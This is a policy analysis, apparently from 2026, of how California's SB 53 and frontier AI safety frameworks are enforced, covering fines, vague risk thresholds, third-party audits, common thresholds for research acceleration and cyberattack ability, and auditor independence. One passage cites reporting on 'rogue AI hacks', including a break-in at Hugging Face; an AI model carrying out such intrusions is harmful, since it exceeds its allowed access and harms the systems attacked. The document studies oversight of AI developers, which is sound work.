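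Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and developers can also be fined for false or misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that nobody systematically checks compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The California Legislature required large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously, but through a channel inside the company. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came from outside the government, and no penalty under the law appears to have been made public.

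A $1 million fine would not deter a developer that saved $250 million by understating a tier, as in the earlier illustration, even if detection were certain, though bad publicity might. The European fine is large enough to matter by itself. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. With a fine that size, understating would pay only if the chance of detection were below about 17%.

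SB 53 is weak partly by design. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended "trust but verify", in which companies design their own practices and disclose evidence that the government can check. Lobbying also helped weaken the law, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

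California may soon go much further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing both during training and before release, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators introduced two bills on 7 December. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53's enforcement and add evaluators who work inside the companies. SB 27 would let the government limit the share of computing power used for AI research, and potentially how fast models improve, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Neither bill has passed.

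### Whether the law rewards vague frameworks

Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework rather than a common standard. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less or by promising it more vaguely. If OpenAI's framework promised a High rating for any model that fixed 33 of the 41 research bugs, the attorney general could easily check whether OpenAI had kept that promise, but a promise to weigh all the available evidence would be much harder to break.

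Anthropic's policies have become vaguer in ways that fit this worry. In version 3.2, from April 2026, Anthropic doesn't name in advance the tests that would show a model had crossed a biology threshold. It makes that judgment in each system card instead. Up to version 3.0, it compared any speedup in AI research with the pace from 2018 to 2024, which outsiders could estimate. It now uses the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, which is harder to estimate.

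An honest developer might also want looser wording, because under a law that punishes broken promises, a badly worded threshold is a legal risk even if the developer's judgment of the model is sound. In April, for example, Anthropic wrote that its upper biology threshold, taken literally, covered "many models already". But it placed Claude Opus 4.7 below that threshold because the wording did not match the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text.

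The timing weakens the case that SB 53 caused the change. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law. Developers also had other reasons to revise their policies, including outdated tests and models close to the old thresholds. They do have an incentive to be vague, but nobody has shown that this incentive has changed a framework.

A regulator could require developers to provide a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. If developers had to file every indicative threshold before testing began, they could no longer choose a pass mark after seeing the score. They would then be tempted to file very high thresholds, so somebody would also have to judge whether the thresholds were reasonable.

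### Checking the rules or deciding the tier

That judgment is beyond the scope of some audits. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its use are good enough. Deciding the tier afresh is a separate task again. For Astra's rating below High in self-improvement, the three would ask different questions:

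| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Compliance review | Did OpenAI set the threshold for its bug test in advance and follow its own procedure? |
| Adequacy review | Is that threshold a sensible sign that a model helps as much as a mid-career engineer? |
| Outside classification | Does Astra belong in the High tier? |

A compliance reviewer could have found out what OpenAI's unpublished threshold was and when OpenAI chose it. But OpenAI could have passed the review with an unreasonably high threshold, as long as it had set it beforehand. Compliance reviews make it harder for developers to depart quietly from their frameworks, which gives them more reason to adopt frameworks that are easy to satisfy.

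Reviews also vary greatly in depth. In the lightest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the four largest accounting firms reads documents such as organization charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the fullest version, subject experts join the accountants and inspect code and monitoring systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays some work until it complies in key areas. A developer required to obtain "a review" would have good reason to choose the lightest version, and the public might not know the difference.

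*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, which would tell readers how much an auditor had been able to check:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system.
- **Level 2** adds more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and covers the company as a whole.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

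The proposal recommends level 1 as a baseline and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, so they could dispute a tier but would not assign one. Their findings would lapse once the facts behind them changed, such as after a new release. A body like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to be strict. Governments could encourage audits by requiring them of companies that sell AI to the state.

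The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work if governments adopted the plan. These staff also know better than most people what access an evaluator needs.

### Common thresholds

Even thorough audits would leave the companies' tiers hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum thresholds, each with a fixed way of measuring it. A company could still set stricter thresholds.

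For AI research, they propose that a company crosses the threshold when, for at least three months, its models improve at least five times as fast as their earlier trend. They measure this with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and they apply it to Claude Mythos Preview.

| Claude models | Index score | Days between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (earlier trend) | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
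| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

Both gains are 16 points. The first took 357 days and the second 134, so progress became 2.66 times as fast (357 ÷ 134), well below the threshold of five. Anterola and colleagues skip Opus 4.6 because it came out only 61 days before Mythos, and the rule requires at least three months between the two models. Comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6 would have given 3.29, also below the threshold.

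This method removes the developer's choice of test, pass mark and baseline, and it does not depend on a staff survey. However, it still depends on the developer's data. The scores came from Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses a different selection of benchmarks from the public one.

The method would also give developers a reason to adjust their release dates. If a new Claude model scored 24 points more than one released 100 days earlier, measured progress would be 5.4 times as fast as the old trend. Waiting another ten days to release the same model would lower the figure to 4.9. Anterola and colleagues suggest auditing unreleased models if companies start doing this.

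A more serious weakness is that slower but longer acceleration never crosses the threshold. Five times the normal pace for three months produces one extra year of progress, the same as double the normal pace for a year. Anterola and colleagues use this equivalence to reconcile OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. But four times the normal pace for a year produces three extra years and stays below their threshold. A limit on total extra progress would catch both cases.

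The proposed cyber threshold is simpler. A model crosses the lowest level if it completes a particular 32-step attack on a simulated company network even once, within a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. No model had done so before 2026. GPT-5.5 has since succeeded in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded three times in one evaluation and in six of ten attempts in a later one. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, while Anthropic had no cyber tier for Mythos. Under the common threshold, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

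Anterola and colleagues require a statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero, but the bound they chose is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty, so a developer that could choose the number would prefer ten.

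A common threshold could not be set for biology, because no test in that field is at once hard enough for current models, accepted across the industry and broad enough to cover every step from planning to release of a weapon. Biology is also where developers have the most reason to choose a low risk tier, so a common threshold would help most there. No existing authority can punish a company for ignoring the other two thresholds.

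### A signed explanation of claims and tiers

A regulator could instead require each developer that publishes a risk tier to list its main public claims about the same ability, restate them in the threshold's terms and explain any difference between the claims and the tier. The chief executive would sign the document, as US chief executives already do for their companies' financial reports.

This rule would have affected self-improvement ratings most. OpenAI would have had to explain why a system it called an automated research intern, and agents that did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, gave its researchers less help than the High threshold requires. The rule would also have to cover claims made soon after a rating, because OpenAI announced the intern three days after publishing Astra's tier. If the rule also required a best estimate and a range, Anthropic would have had to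 publish both for its speedup, instead of telling the public only that it was "not yet" a factor of two.

The rule would change little in cybersecurity, since OpenAI both advertised Astra's skill and rated the model Critical. In biology, developers make few public claims that bear on the threshold. A company with no tier for AI research, like Meta in 2025, would have to write "not assessed" beside any claim about self-improving models, which could embarrass it into assessing them.

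The rule would do harm if it punished the difference itself. Developers could respond by withholding data they have no duty to publish and stopping engineers from talking about their work, while keeping the tiers the same. Some American companies' reports similarly became less informative once a higher profit meant more tax.

A safer rule would cover only launch materials, investor documents and statements by senior executives, and would punish false or missing explanations. SB 53 already bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith, so California could add the rule without creating a new offense. Developers could still avoid the rule by being vague, because nobody can restate a phrase like Brockman's "spiritual concept" in the terms of a safety threshold.

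### Objections to outside classification

Auditors who depend on the companies they audit may be lenient, as the trial in Gujarat showed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option is a levy on developers, which a public body would use to pay auditors it chooses. Auditors would then not need to please developers to get work, although some might still hope for a job at an AI company.

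That hope is realistic, because few people have the necessary skills. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

The number of evaluators needed is not huge. METR's study of Anthropic's research took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If five developers each released four major models a year, and each model needed that much work for each of three risk categories, the total would be 1,650 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 36 people. But News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that dozens of countries want mandatory audits. If each country insisted on its own audits, there would not be enough evaluators.

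With a legal right of access, evaluators would not have to rely on a developer's goodwill, but more people would see valuable secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Secure reading rooms and records of who opened which file would reduce the risk but slow the work.

Delay is a problem even without such precautions, because eleven weeks is longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator could avoid much of the delay by letting a developer release a model immediately with the higher tier's safeguards, then relax them if the evaluator agreed that the lower tier was right. The developer would then want to hand over its evidence quickly. This would work less well if the higher tier required the developer to halt development.

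Outsiders, including governments, advocacy groups and rival companies, can have their own reasons to want a particular answer. A government that wanted a model for its armed forces might rate it too low, and one in a dispute with the developer might rate it too high. Mistral, a French developer of models that anyone can download, told Axios it saw a risk in a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". A single official body that classified models in secret would raise the same concern.

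One safeguard against leniency is to use the higher of the developer's tier and the outsider's. Suppose each underrates a dangerous model 30% of the time and overrates a harmless one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The rule would underrate the dangerous model only when both did, which is 9% of the time, but it would overrate the harmless model when either did, which is 19% of the time. An outsider that relied on the developer's own tests would share many of its errors, so the benefit would be smaller. The rule also doesn't protect a developer from an outsider that deliberately exaggerates the danger. For that, the developer would need published reasons for the rating and a right of appeal.

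### Policing claims about AGI

Nobody needs to police claims about AGI while no law or contract depends on them. An official test would force a government to choose among rival definitions, and the first company to pass could use the result as government-approved advertising. Securities and consumer law already give investors and customers some protection. If a future law or contract did depend on AGI, it would be better to specify a measurable ability instead.

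Claims about self-improvement deserve more attention because safety frameworks already cover that ability and California may soon restrict it. Newsom's recommendations would allow the state to cap the use of AI that designs its own successor without human input. SB 27 would make developers wait before using new models for AI research. If either became law, a company that boasted about automating its research could attract limits on that research. Developers would then have a reason to play down what they now advertise, and regulators could no longer rely on company announcements for early warning.
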